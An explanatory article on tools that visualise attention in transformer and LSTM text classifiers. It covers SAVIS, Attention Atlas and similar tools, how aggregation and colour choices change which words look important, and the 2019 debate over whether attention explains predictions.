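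An edit can change the correct answer, in which case the classifier's prediction should change too. In an example with a question-answering model, Liu and colleagues removed "partial" from a question about a passage that mentions the Falcon 9 rocket. The model gave a different answer, which was correct for the new question. PAIR similarly warns that a user who changes "this movie is good" to "this movie is terrible" should also change the true label from positive to negative before adding the edited sentence to the dataset. Otherwise, LIT will count a correct prediction as an error when it calculates accuracy.

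## Attention in longer texts and current models: SAVIS and Attention Atlas

A plot of attention between individual tokens becomes unreadable for long texts. In a Wikipedia article of 2,233 tokens, one head produces almost 5 million weights. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVIS, a Python library that computes a single score for each pair of sentences. The article has 50 sentences, so a plot of these scores needs at most 2,500 points. Attention Atlas, a web application available in 2026, has its own version of this score and a detector that marks biased words. Both tools need the model's attention weights, which many current models don't store by default.

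### The largest weight between two sentences

The SAVIS score, inter-sentence attention (ISA), is the largest weight that any token in one sentence gives to any token in another, in any head of any layer:

$$\text{ISA}(S_a,S_b)=\max_{h}\;\max_{i\in S_a,\,j\in S_b}\;\max_{l}\;A_{l,h}(i,j)$$

Here $S_a$ is the sentence that draws information, $S_b$ is the sentence it draws from, and $A_{l,h}(i,j)$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. Seo and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies each weight by a value vector, which is probably an error because the result would be a vector instead of a single number.

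SAVIS uses the maximum because an average can hide a strong weight in a single head, but this means one weight decides the whole score. For two 20-token sentences in a model the size of BERT-base, that weight is the largest of 57,600, and longer sentences are more likely to produce a large one. In a head that always attends to the previous token, the first token of a sentence gives nearly all its attention to the last token of the sentence before, so neighbouring sentences can score close to 1 whatever they are about.

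In one of the paper's examples, a model ended its reasoning in one sentence and gave its rating in the next, and the ISA between the two sentences was 1.0. Seo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning affected the rating. It may well have, but the score doesn't establish this, because a previous-token head would have produced the same score.

SAVIS runs in a notebook and draws the scores as a grid of dots, with stronger colours for higher scores. Hovering over a dot shows the two sentences and their score. The user can then select the pair and view its token weights as a heat map, or open it in BertViz. The paper describes no display of class probabilities.

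### Twenty people look for a model's mistakes

Seo and colleagues tested SAVIS on classification tasks, although the classifier was Gemma 7B, a generative model. Gemma rated each text 0 or 1 on four aspects of the public's relationship with an organisation, such as trust and satisfaction. The texts were 100 public comments on a US environmental law and 230 Amazon reviews.

In the first case study, one comment strongly supported the law, but Gemma rated its trust as 0. The ISA between the comment's opening sentence and the rating was only 0.06. The public relations practitioners using SAVIS changed the prompt so that Gemma reasoned before rating, and its average accuracy on the comments rose from 77.5% to 94%. On the reviews, they noticed that Gemma treated statements like "I would have given 5 stars if..." as praise. Rewording the prompt raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.9%.

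Asking a model to reason first is a standard remedy that the practitioners could have tried without an attention display. The paper also reports no separate test set, so the new prompts may partly overfit the texts in which the practitioners found the mistakes.

In a later comparison with other tools, twenty participants spent 60 minutes on each dataset, looking for errors and revising the prompt. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after those revisions. Each cell gives the result for the comments, then for the reviews.

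| Tool | Errors found | Minutes to find an error | Prompt revisions | Gemma's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS with BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 91.75% / 87.72% |
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 88.50% / 84.95% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 2.5 / 3.4 | 87.75% / 84.46% |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 86.25% / 83.70% |
| No visualisation | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 83.13% / 83.10% |

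The gap between SAVIS and Dodrio is small, and the paper gives no measure of how much participants varied. The larger gap, between using any tool and using none, is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define an error. Gemma initially got 90 of its 400 comment ratings wrong, so people who found 1.5 errors in an hour almost certainly weren't counting wrong ratings. They may have been counting causes of mistakes, but then someone had to decide which causes were real, and the paper doesn't explain how. The times add little, since most are close to 60 minutes divided by the number of errors found.

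The paper doesn't explain how it assigned participants to tools either, and its numbers are puzzling. It describes them as averages from 20 participants, but all 40 accuracy figures (five conditions, four aspects, two datasets) correspond to a whole or half number of texts, as averages of two results would. But an average of 7.2 errors can't come from two people. Without the individual results, the comparison is at best weak evidence that SAVIS helps.

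The SAVIS evaluation also has no condition with meaningless scores. Any picture that directs people to particular sentences may make them read more carefully. A version of SAVIS with shuffled scores would have tested whether the attention weights themselves helped.

### Attention Atlas and labels for single tokens

*Attention Atlas* is a public application on Hugging Face, which hosts shared models and develops the Transformers library that most of these tools use. Its README describes a master's thesis project but still has placeholders for the names of the author and university. The README mentions a planned user study with 10 to 15 people and gives no results. The listed models are BERT and GPT-2, both of which are older than the application.

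Attention Atlas and SAVIS both report a sentence score called ISA, but they calculate it differently. In Attention Atlas, it is the average fraction of one sentence's attention that goes to another, across all layers and heads and excluding special tokens. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and each gives 0.1 of its attention to another sentence in all 144 heads, spread evenly over that sentence's ten tokens. If one token in one head instead gives 0.9 to a single token of the other sentence, the SAVIS score rises from 0.01 to 0.9, while the Attention Atlas score rises from 0.1000 to 0.1006. Users therefore can't compare ISA scores between the two tools.

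The application's second mode detects biased language with GUS-Net, which Powers, Raza and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Responsible AI in NLP*. In the sentence "All teenagers are lazy", GUS-Net labels "teenagers" as a generalisation and "lazy" as unfair, whereas a text classifier might label the whole sentence as biased. GUS-Net has a third category for stereotypes, and a token can get several labels or none. For each category, the model computes one probability that a token begins a labelled phrase and another that the token continues one.

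The coloured words in this mode are therefore the detector's predictions, whereas shaded words in the other tools are supposed to explain a prediction about the whole text. The label for "lazy" comes from that token's final vector, so the attention row to inspect in the last layer is the one for "lazy" rather than the classification row.

The user can set a threshold for each category, and all three sliders start at 0.50. A token with a probability of 0.45 for "unfair" gets no label at 0.50 but gets one at 0.40, although the model's calculation is the same. Powers and colleagues tuned their thresholds on validation data, and the account behind the application has published a file of thresholds for its BERT detector, *gus-net-bert / optimized_thresholds.npy*. Users who treat the default of 0.50 as a natural boundary could easily misjudge a text.

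An unmarked word may still be harmful. With tuned thresholds, the BERT model that Powers and colleagues trained found 90% of the tokens in stereotypes but only 49% of the unfair ones. The detectors in Attention Atlas are retrained versions, so their figures may differ.

The application also includes a notebook where users record what they expect the model to do and why, what the evidence leaves unresolved, and what could overturn that expectation. The notebook would suit the editing test in the previous section, which starts with a written prediction.

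### Obtaining weights from current models

BertViz and similar tools get attention weights through the `output_attentions` option. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes the result as one array per layer, with a full matrix for each head. But many models now run on faster routines that never store these matrices.

*FlashAttention* (2022) describes the standard procedure, in which the graphics processor computes all the query-key scores and writes them to its main memory. The processor then reads them back to apply softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the value vectors. FlashAttention avoids most of this traffic by processing keys and values in blocks that fit into a small, fast memory on the chip. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), it still computes the softmax correctly because it keeps each token's highest score so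 far and a running sum of exponentials, and corrects them after every block.

Suppose a token's scores are 1 and 2 in the first block and 4 and 3 in the second. After the first block, the highest score is 2, and the sum of exponentials relative to it is $e^{-1}+e^{0}=1.37$. The second block raises the highest score to 4, so the routine multiplies both the old sum and the accumulated output by $e^{-2}$. Adding 1.37 for the two new scores brings the sum to 1.55. Dividing the accumulated output by 1.55 gives the same result as ordinary attention.

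The first score's attention weight is $e^{-3}/1.55$, or about 0.03. The routine finishes computing the total of 1.55 only at the last block, after it has discarded the first block's scores. The output is exact, but the routine never builds an attention matrix that a tool could collect.

This saves a lot of memory. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a layer with 12 heads has about 805 million attention weights, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026).

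Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* lists three fast implementations (`sdpa`, `flash_attention_2` and `flex_attention`) and a plain one called `eager`. To get attention weights, the user loads the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and sets `output_attentions=True`. A change by gante (2025), a contributor, made the library switch to `eager` without a message when the user compiles a model and requests weights.

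It is still worth checking that the weights were returned and that each row adds up to 1. *Attention Interface* describes the weights as an optional output, and *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* records a bug in version 5 of the library that stopped CLIP, a model for images and text, from returning them. The class probabilities should come from the same run as the weights, because implementations can round differently, which could change the predicted class when two classes are nearly tied.

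*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) describes ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT that uses FlashAttention in every layer. Displaying its attention weights therefore means giving up some of its speed. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512, but only every third layer lets all tokens attend to one another. In the other layers, each token attends only within a window of 128 tokens.

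In a long document, the classification token at the start therefore gives a weight of exactly zero to a word 1,000 tokens away in about two thirds of the layers. The model's design fixes this weight at zero regardless of the word's relevance. Even if the word received all of the classification token's attention in the remaining layers, its average over all layers would be only about a third, so it is better to look at the two kinds of layer separately.

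### When the classifier is a generative model

In generative models such as GPT-2 and Gemma, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a classification token at the start of a text would be useless. The class has to come from the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole text. When a batch contains texts of different lengths, that position is the last real token before the padding.

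There are two common ways to get class probabilities. The first multiplies the last token's final vector by a trained matrix, as BERT's classifier does with the classification token. In the second, the user writes a prompt that ends just before the answer and reads the model's probabilities for the possible labels. If the next token is "1" with probability 0.45, "0" with 0.15 and something else with 0.40, dividing the first two by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25.

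With either method, the last-layer row to inspect is the one that produces the class. When Gemma outputs "The answer is 1.", that row belongs to the token just before "1". The rows for "1" and the full stop cannot affect the rating, because the model computes them after generating it. ISA takes the maximum over the whole sentence, so a high score can come from a weight that had no influence on the rating.

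Swapping the order of the question and the film review in the prompt may also produce quite a different picture, because the vectors for "bor" and "##ing", and the attention weights in their rows, can depend on the question only if it comes before the review.

The restriction to earlier tokens also distorts simple summaries of attention. The first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. If each token spread its attention evenly, the second token's weight on itself would be 0.5 and the tenth's 0.1, so AttViz's diagonal would wrongly make the start of the text look important. Column sums are also biased toward early tokens, because every token can attend to the first, while the last receives attention only from itself.

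This effect is stronger in real models. In GPT-2, the first position receives about 40% of all attention, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). Excluding special tokens, as Attention Atlas does, may not solve the problem, because GPT-2's tokeniser normally adds no start token, so the first position holds an ordinary word.

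Labelling individual tokens is even harder for a generative model. The account that published Attention Atlas has also released *gus-net-gpt2*, a GPT-2 version of the bias detector. GPT-2 can't use the rest of the sentence when it labels the first word, so it must give "Immigrants" the same probabilities in "Immigrants are job-stealers" and "Immigrants are welcome", whereas BERT can give it different ones.

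A generative model that writes out the labels avoids this restriction, since it can read the whole sentence first, but it may produce too many or too few labels. Powers and colleagues fine-tuned three generative models from 2024 to return one set of labels per token. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, returned a list of the right length for only 216 of 374 test texts, and the smallest of the three did so for 54.

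## How display choices change which words look important

The tools described so far select and summarise attention weights differently, and this can change which words stand out. The table compares the tools. "Editing" means changing something inside the tool and getting a new result.

| Tool | Weights shown | Layers and heads | Aggregation | Class probabilities | Editing | User testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
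| AttViz | Each token's weight on itself | One row per head, layer not stated | Mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation or entropy over heads | Bar with all classes | None | None reported |
| neat-vision | One per token, supplied by the user | User's choice beforehand | User's choice beforehand | All classes, optional | None | None reported |
| BertViz | Every pair of tokens | Any heads in one layer, or thumbnails of all | None | None | None | Only in the SAVIS comparison |
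| Dodrio | Pairs above a threshold | Selected heads, with an overview of all | Column sums, to score heads | Predicted label only | None | Only in the SAVIS comparison |
| Attention Flows | Links above a threshold, starting from the classification token | All layers, all or selected heads | Number of heads above the threshold | None described | None | Comments from ten people |
| Liu and colleagues' 2018 library | Every pair of words across two sentences | One matrix, no separate heads | None for sentence pairs | Triangle with several predictions | Text and weights | Comments from five students |
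| LIT | Every pair of tokens | Each layer and head | None | All classes | Text | None reported |
| SAVIS | One score per pair of sentences | All layers and heads | Maximum | None described | None | Comparison with 20 people |
| Attention Atlas | Every pair of tokens, and one score per pair of sentences | Each head, or all together for sentences | Average, for sentences | None for the whole text | Text | Planned |

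LIT is the only one of the transformer tools that puts attention, all the class probabilities and a text editor on one screen. The only comparison in which people had a set task used SAVIS, which doesn't show class probabilities.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A classifier reads four tokens: the classification token, "not", "bor" and "##ing". A real BERT input would also end with a separator. Each row of the table shows how one token divides its attention in head 1, and the last line gives the average of each column.

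| Token drawing information | Classification token | "not" | "bor" | "##ing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "bor" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "##ing" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Column average | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.175 |

A display of the classification row would highlight "not", at 0.60, over "bor", at 0.20. A display of the diagonal, as in AttViz, would highlight "bor", whose attention weight to itself is 0.60, compared with 0.10 for "not". "bor" also has the higher column average, 0.375 against 0.225.

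All three displays are accurate. But if head 1 is in the last layer of a BERT-style classifier, only the classification token's row of attention weights can affect the prediction, so "not" is the word to highlight.

Some tools let the user choose the row. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface where the user clicks on a token to shade the text according to that token's row in one head. In the example, clicking on the classification token would make "not" darkest, and clicking on "##ing" would make "bor" darkest. A screenshot of the shaded text is hard to interpret unless it also shows which token the user clicked on.

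### Joining the pieces of a word

Suppose the layer has a second head, whose classification row is (0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.40). Averaging the two heads' rows gives 0.35 for "not", 0.30 for "bor" and 0.25 for "##ing". To shade whole words, the tool then has to combine the last two numbers into one for "boring".

If a tokenizer splits "boring" into two pieces with weights of 0.30 and 0.25, the word's weight is 0.55 when the tool adds them, 0.275 when it averages them, and 0.30 when it takes the larger. If "not" has a weight between 0.30 and 0.55, "boring" ranks above it only when the tool adds the pieces.

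The attention weights in a row are shares of a total, so the natural way to get a word's weight is to add the weights of its pieces. The classification token then gives 55% of its attention to the two pieces of "boring", and the word weights still add up to 1 with the classification token's own 0.10. But adding gives more weight to words that the tokeniser splits, which tend to be rare. If the classification token spread its attention evenly, each token would get 0.25, and "boring" would get twice as much as "not" just because it has two pieces.

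Comparing each word's total attention with its share under an even split removes the advantage of words that are split into more pieces. "Boring" gets 0.55 where an even split would give 0.50, or 1.1 times its share, while "not" gets 1.4 times its share. Averaging the attention on each word's pieces always ranks the words in the same order as this comparison. Adding the pieces is therefore useful for finding where most of the attention goes, and averaging them is useful for finding which words get more than their length would predict.

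If a tool gives a split word the larger of its pieces' weights, the result can also depend on whether it joins the pieces before or after averaging the heads. If head 2 gave 0.30 to "bor" and 0.50 to "##ing", averaging the heads first would give the pieces 0.25 and 0.30, so "boring" would get 0.30. Taking the larger weight in each head first would give 0.20 in head 1 and 0.50 in head 2, so "boring" would average 0.35 and tie with "not".

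None of these rules works well on the diagonal, which contains only each piece's attention to itself. If "boring" is treated as one word, its attention to itself in head 1 should also include the attention its pieces give each other. "Bor" gives the two pieces 0.70 in total and "##ing" gives them 0.80, so the word's average attention to itself is 0.75. The diagonal values are 0.60 and 0.30, which give 0.90 if added and 0.45 if averaged. AttViz avoids the problem by displaying the pieces separately, as Škrlj and colleagues' screenshots show, but the user then has to combine the colours by eye.

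### Averaging over heads

The average in the example doesn't match either head. When the weights of a word's pieces are added together, head 1 gives 0.60 to "not" and 0.30 to "boring", and head 2 gives 0.10 to "not" and 0.80 to "boring". The averages, 0.35 for "not" and 0.55 for "boring", would be the same if both heads had given those weights.

This disagreement matters because heads can differ greatly in how much they affect the output, yet a plain average counts them equally. If switching off head 2 barely changed the class probabilities, "not" would probably be the better word to highlight.

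Taking the maximum over heads, as SAVIS does, gives 0.60 to "not" and 0.40 to each piece of "boring". "Not" ranks highest unless the tool adds the two pieces, which gives "boring" 0.80. The four maxima add up to 1.50, so they are no longer shares of attention.

When a display counts heads above a threshold, as DeRose and colleagues' Attention Flows does, the result depends on the threshold. At 0.15, "bor" passes in both heads, and "not" and "##ing" pass in one each. At 0.30, each of the three passes in one head. At 0.50, only "not" still passes. A user could produce any of these three patterns by changing only the threshold.

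A simple improvement is to print the range across heads beside the average, for example "not: 0.35 (0.10 to 0.60)". This takes little space and lets the user see when to look at the heads separately.

### Colour scales

After a tool has one number per token, it still has to turn the numbers into shades. On a fixed scale, white always means 0 and the darkest shade always means 1. A scale set for each text adapts to that text's own weights. One common version is min–max scaling:

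$$\text{shade}=\frac{a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

Here $a$ is the token's weight, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest weights in the text. Liu and colleagues applied this to one set of weights in their question-answering demonstration to make the differences easier to see.

Min-max scaling, which maps the smallest weight to 0 (white) and the largest to 1 (darkest), makes even very small differences visible. The averaged weights of 0.35 for "not", 0.30 for "bor" and 0.25 for "##ing" become shades of 1, 0.5 and 0, so "##ing" turns white although its weight is more than two thirds of that of "not". A longer text whose weights all lay between 0.010 and 0.012 would also use the full range from white to darkest. Including the classification token, whose weight is 0.10, lowers the minimum and so changes every shade except the darkest. "bor" rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and "##ing"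 from 0 to 0.6.

Dividing by the largest weight instead keeps the ratios between the weights, giving shades of 1, 0.86 and 0.71. But any scale set separately for each text can mislead a user who edits the text. Suppose the user replaces "not" with another word, which gets a weight of 0.60, while "bor" stays at 0.30. The shade of "bor" falls from 0.86 to 0.50, and the user may conclude that the classifier now gives it less attention.

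A fixed scale avoids this, but it makes long texts look blank. If attention is spread evenly, each token scores 0.10 in a ten-token text and about 0.008 in a 128-token text. The same problem affects Seo and colleagues' main illustration of SAVIS, which shows a sentence plot beside a token heat map of the same article, both on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The sentence plot has darker points partly because each of its scores is a maximum. The token map might have shown more with a scale suited to its smaller values.

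To help readers compare texts of different lengths, a tool could shade each weight by its ratio to an even share. A weight of 0.35 is 1.4 times an even share among four tokens and about 45 times an even share among 128.

Dodrio's scales are unusually clear. According to Wang and colleagues, its colours and circle sizes follow fixed ranges, so users can compare the circles of two models directly. It also uses a colour space designed so that equal steps in a score should look roughly equal to people. Attention Flows caps the peaks in its small line charts at three heads, so a token that three heads attend to looks the same as one that ten heads attend to.

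Colours also mean different things in different tools. In BertViz's neuron view, as Vig describes it, blue marks positive numbers and orange negative ones. In the 2023 interface by Li and colleagues, blue marks tokens that count against the model's output and red marks those that count for it. The same interface also uses blue and red to distinguish two kinds of attention head. In Dodrio, blue marks heads whose attention follows grammar. Attention weights are never negative, so the safest choice is a single colour that runs from light to dark. A red and blue scale could easily make a low weight look like evidence against the predicted class.

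### Hiding the special tokens

Many displays leave out the classification token and the separator because they aren't words. They can then keep the other weights unchanged or rescale them to add up to 1. In the example, rescaling turns 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 into 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28, which makes little difference.

Hiding special tokens and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 greatly changes the display when the special tokens have most of the weight, as they often do in BERT. If the special tokens get 0.90 and three words get 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, rescaling changes the words' weights to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The head then seems to concentrate on one word, although all three words together get only a tenth of its attention. Without rescaling, the words would look pale, which reflects the head more accurately.

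Rescaling can also change which word comes first if the tool does it before averaging over heads. The table uses two new invented heads.

| | Special tokens | "not" | "boring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average, no rescaling | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Average first, then rescale | | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Rescale each head, then average | | 0.57 | 0.43 |

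Rescaling each head before averaging puts "not" ahead of "boring", because head A's small difference in attention in favor of "not" then has as much influence as head B's larger difference in favor of "boring". Averaging before rescaling keeps "boring" ahead, and is usually the better choice because head A gives so little attention to either word.

*Attention Atlas* states that its sentence score excludes special tokens, which leaves open whether the remaining weights are rescaled. If a sentence gives 0.60 of its attention to special tokens, 0.30 to itself and 0.10 to another sentence, the other sentence scores 0.10 without rescaling and 0.25 with it.

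### Ways to display the class probabilities

A predicted label alone, as in Dodrio, hides near ties that a full bar like AttViz's makes visible.

Showing the runner-up class and its probability can help users decide which words to examine. Suppose a five-topic classifier gives business 0.45 for each of two articles. For the first, politics has 0.43 and the other three topics share 0.12. For the second, the other four topics have about 0.14 each. With the first article, the user can look for words that favour business over politics and test them by editing. The second result suggests that the classifier found little evidence for any topic, so looking for one decisive word is less likely to help. With only two classes, the runner-up adds no information because its probability is always 1 minus the winner's.

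The runner-up, the model's second most probable answer, can also help predict the effect of an edit. After Liu and colleagues edited their question about the Falcon 9 rocket, the model switched to its previous runner-up. This is only one example, but it seems sensible to note the runner-up before editing a text and then check whether the probability moves there or elsewhere.

The bar is less useful for comparing many edited versions of a text, because its middle segments start at a different place each time. The triangle in the 2018 library makes that comparison easier. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) use the same triangle in *NLIZE*, a larger system. When a prediction is wrong, *NLIZE* can also search for a small change to the model that would produce the right class, and summarise which parts of the model changed.

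When a plot has many points, it is hard to tell which edit produced which prediction. A tool could instead draw a line from 0 to 1 for each class and place a labelled dot on each line for every version of the text. This would also work for more than three classes.

Users should also check what the probabilities refer to. *Attention Atlas* lists five words with their probabilities beside its attention displays, but these are BERT's top predictions for a masked word, not classes of the text. A high probability there does not measure how sure a classifier is.

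### What a display should state

A reader can interpret a shaded text only if the display or its caption gives the settings behind it. For the example, with invented probabilities for three classes, a sufficient caption would be:

> This display shows attention from the classification token in layer 12. It adds the weights for the pieces of each word, then averages the totals over heads 1 and 2. The average is 0.35 for "not" (range 0.10 to 0.60) and 0.55 for "boring" (range 0.30 to 0.80). The display hides the classification token, which has a weight of 0.10, and does not rescale the other weights. White is 0 and the darkest shade is 1 in every text. The class probabilities are 0.48 for positive, 0.41 for neutral and 0.11 for negative.

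If the tool hides weak links, the caption should also state the threshold. Seo and colleagues list a threshold of 0.10 for the public comments in their case studies and 0.25 for the product reviews, so a link with a score of 0.20 would be shown for the comments but hidden for the reviews. If the classifier's probabilities are temperature-scaled, the caption should give the temperature too.

People tend to forget such settings, so it helps if the tool saves them. The notebook in *Attention Atlas* records the conditions of each entry automatically. neat-vision can't do this, because its file format, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, has no field for the layer, the head or the rule for joining pieces. But each text has an identifier that can be any string, so whoever prepares the file could write the settings there.

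## The dispute over attention as explanation

People who shade words by attention usually assume the darkest words are responsible for the prediction. Three papers tested this assumption in 2019 and started a continuing argument, partly about experiments and partly about what "explanation" means. Most of their classifiers added attention near the end of a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. None of the papers tested a transformer like BERT.

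### A classifier with one list of weights

The usual model in these experiments was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1. For a task with two classes, the probability of the positive class is

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

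where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose $s_t$ in a film review is −4 for "boring", −2 for "short" and 0 for "plot", and attention is split equally between "boring" and "plot". The attention-weighted total is −2, which gives a probability of 0.12 for "positive". Putting all the attention on "short" gives the same total and the same probability. Both sides of the dispute accept that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, but they disagree about what this implies for attention as an explanation.

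### Comparing attention with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention faithfully explains a model's predictions. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction. They trained LSTMs on seven two-class tasks and on question answering and natural language inference.

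They used two measures for comparison. One was the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, was the change in the prediction when a word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average tau for five of the tasks, as a range where the two classes differ.

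| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

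Leave-one-out comes closest to what a user of these tools wants to know. A tau of 0.30 means that attention and leave-one-out rank about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Attention therefore carries some information about which words matter, but not much.

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately, so each vector describes only one word. Attention agrees with gradients much better in this model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens the agreement, because its vector for "boring" can contain information from the whole review.

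Kendall's tau could make attention look worse than it is. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is close to random, which lowers the correlation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores are subject to the same noise and still agree with each other better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with natural language inference as the exception. They also concede that attention might do well on the few most important words, which are the ones people look at in a shaded text.

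### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace next kept each text's word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. In one negative film review, attention emphasised "waste" and the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.01. The median change after shuffling was 0.006.

Jain and Wallace then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search got close to the maximum. In the film review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the probability was still 0.01.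 Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

The limit of 0.01 allows larger changes in the total score when the classifier is confident. At a probability of 0.01, the search could raise the score by 0.7 or lower it without limit, but at 0.50 it could move the score by only 0.04 in either direction.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record strongly indicate the diagnosis. Attention seems to be a better guide to the evidence when that evidence is concentrated in a few words.

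### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Rescaling keeps the combined vector from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training. They left the word vectors unchanged, so the test shows only whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, which is an easier standard than identifying the important words in the text.

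Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of film, business and product reviews. Some of the models combined words into sentences and then sentences into a document, with attention at both steps. In these models, they removed the sentence with the highest attention weight and, separately, a random sentence. In 8–12% of texts, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class but removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in about 1–3% of texts, and in 84–90% neither removal changed the class.

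Attention therefore did better than chance, but removing the most attended sentence usually didn't change the predicted class. This isn't strong evidence against attention, since a question about sport may mention the sport in three sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good.

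Ranking by attention changed the predicted class after fewer removals than a random order, but often after more than ranking by gradients. In every model whose vectors included context, the texts where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Models that applied attention directly to hundreds of words often kept their prediction until almost nothing was left. When Serrano and Smith limited each word's context to its nearest neighbours, the class changed sooner. With no context, it changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This pattern fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the LSTM.

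The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because Serrano and Smith computed them from the class the model had chosen, whereas attention weights aren't tied to a particular class. A heavily weighted sentence may support the second most likely class, in which case removing it strengthens the original prediction. Serrano and Smith recognise that attention might mark items that push towards any class, which their test would miss.

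Later summaries sometimes make Serrano and Smith's results sound more dramatic than their own conclusion does. For example, the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance and advise against treating it as the justification for a decision.

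### Weights that a model could have learned

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention agrees poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, but they object to Jain and Wallace's altered weights. A trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the model learns to use its output. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a single model would produce those weights across a dataset. They acknowledge that the attention component might be unlikely to produce these weights.

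Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the search was bound to succeed. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, each with its own attention weight. The weights only have to add up to 1 and give roughly the right total score, so many different sets of weights would work.

They propose four tests of their own. The table shows results for LSTMs and for a simple model that processes each word without context. The figures are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive texts that the model labels as positive.

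| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained to use different weights | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
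| Simple model, weights from an LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The equal-weights test checks whether a task needs attention. On the two news tasks, which the table omits, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped those tasks, since shuffling weights that the model doesn't need proves nothing about attention in other tasks. The test takes little work to run on a classifier with a single attention layer.

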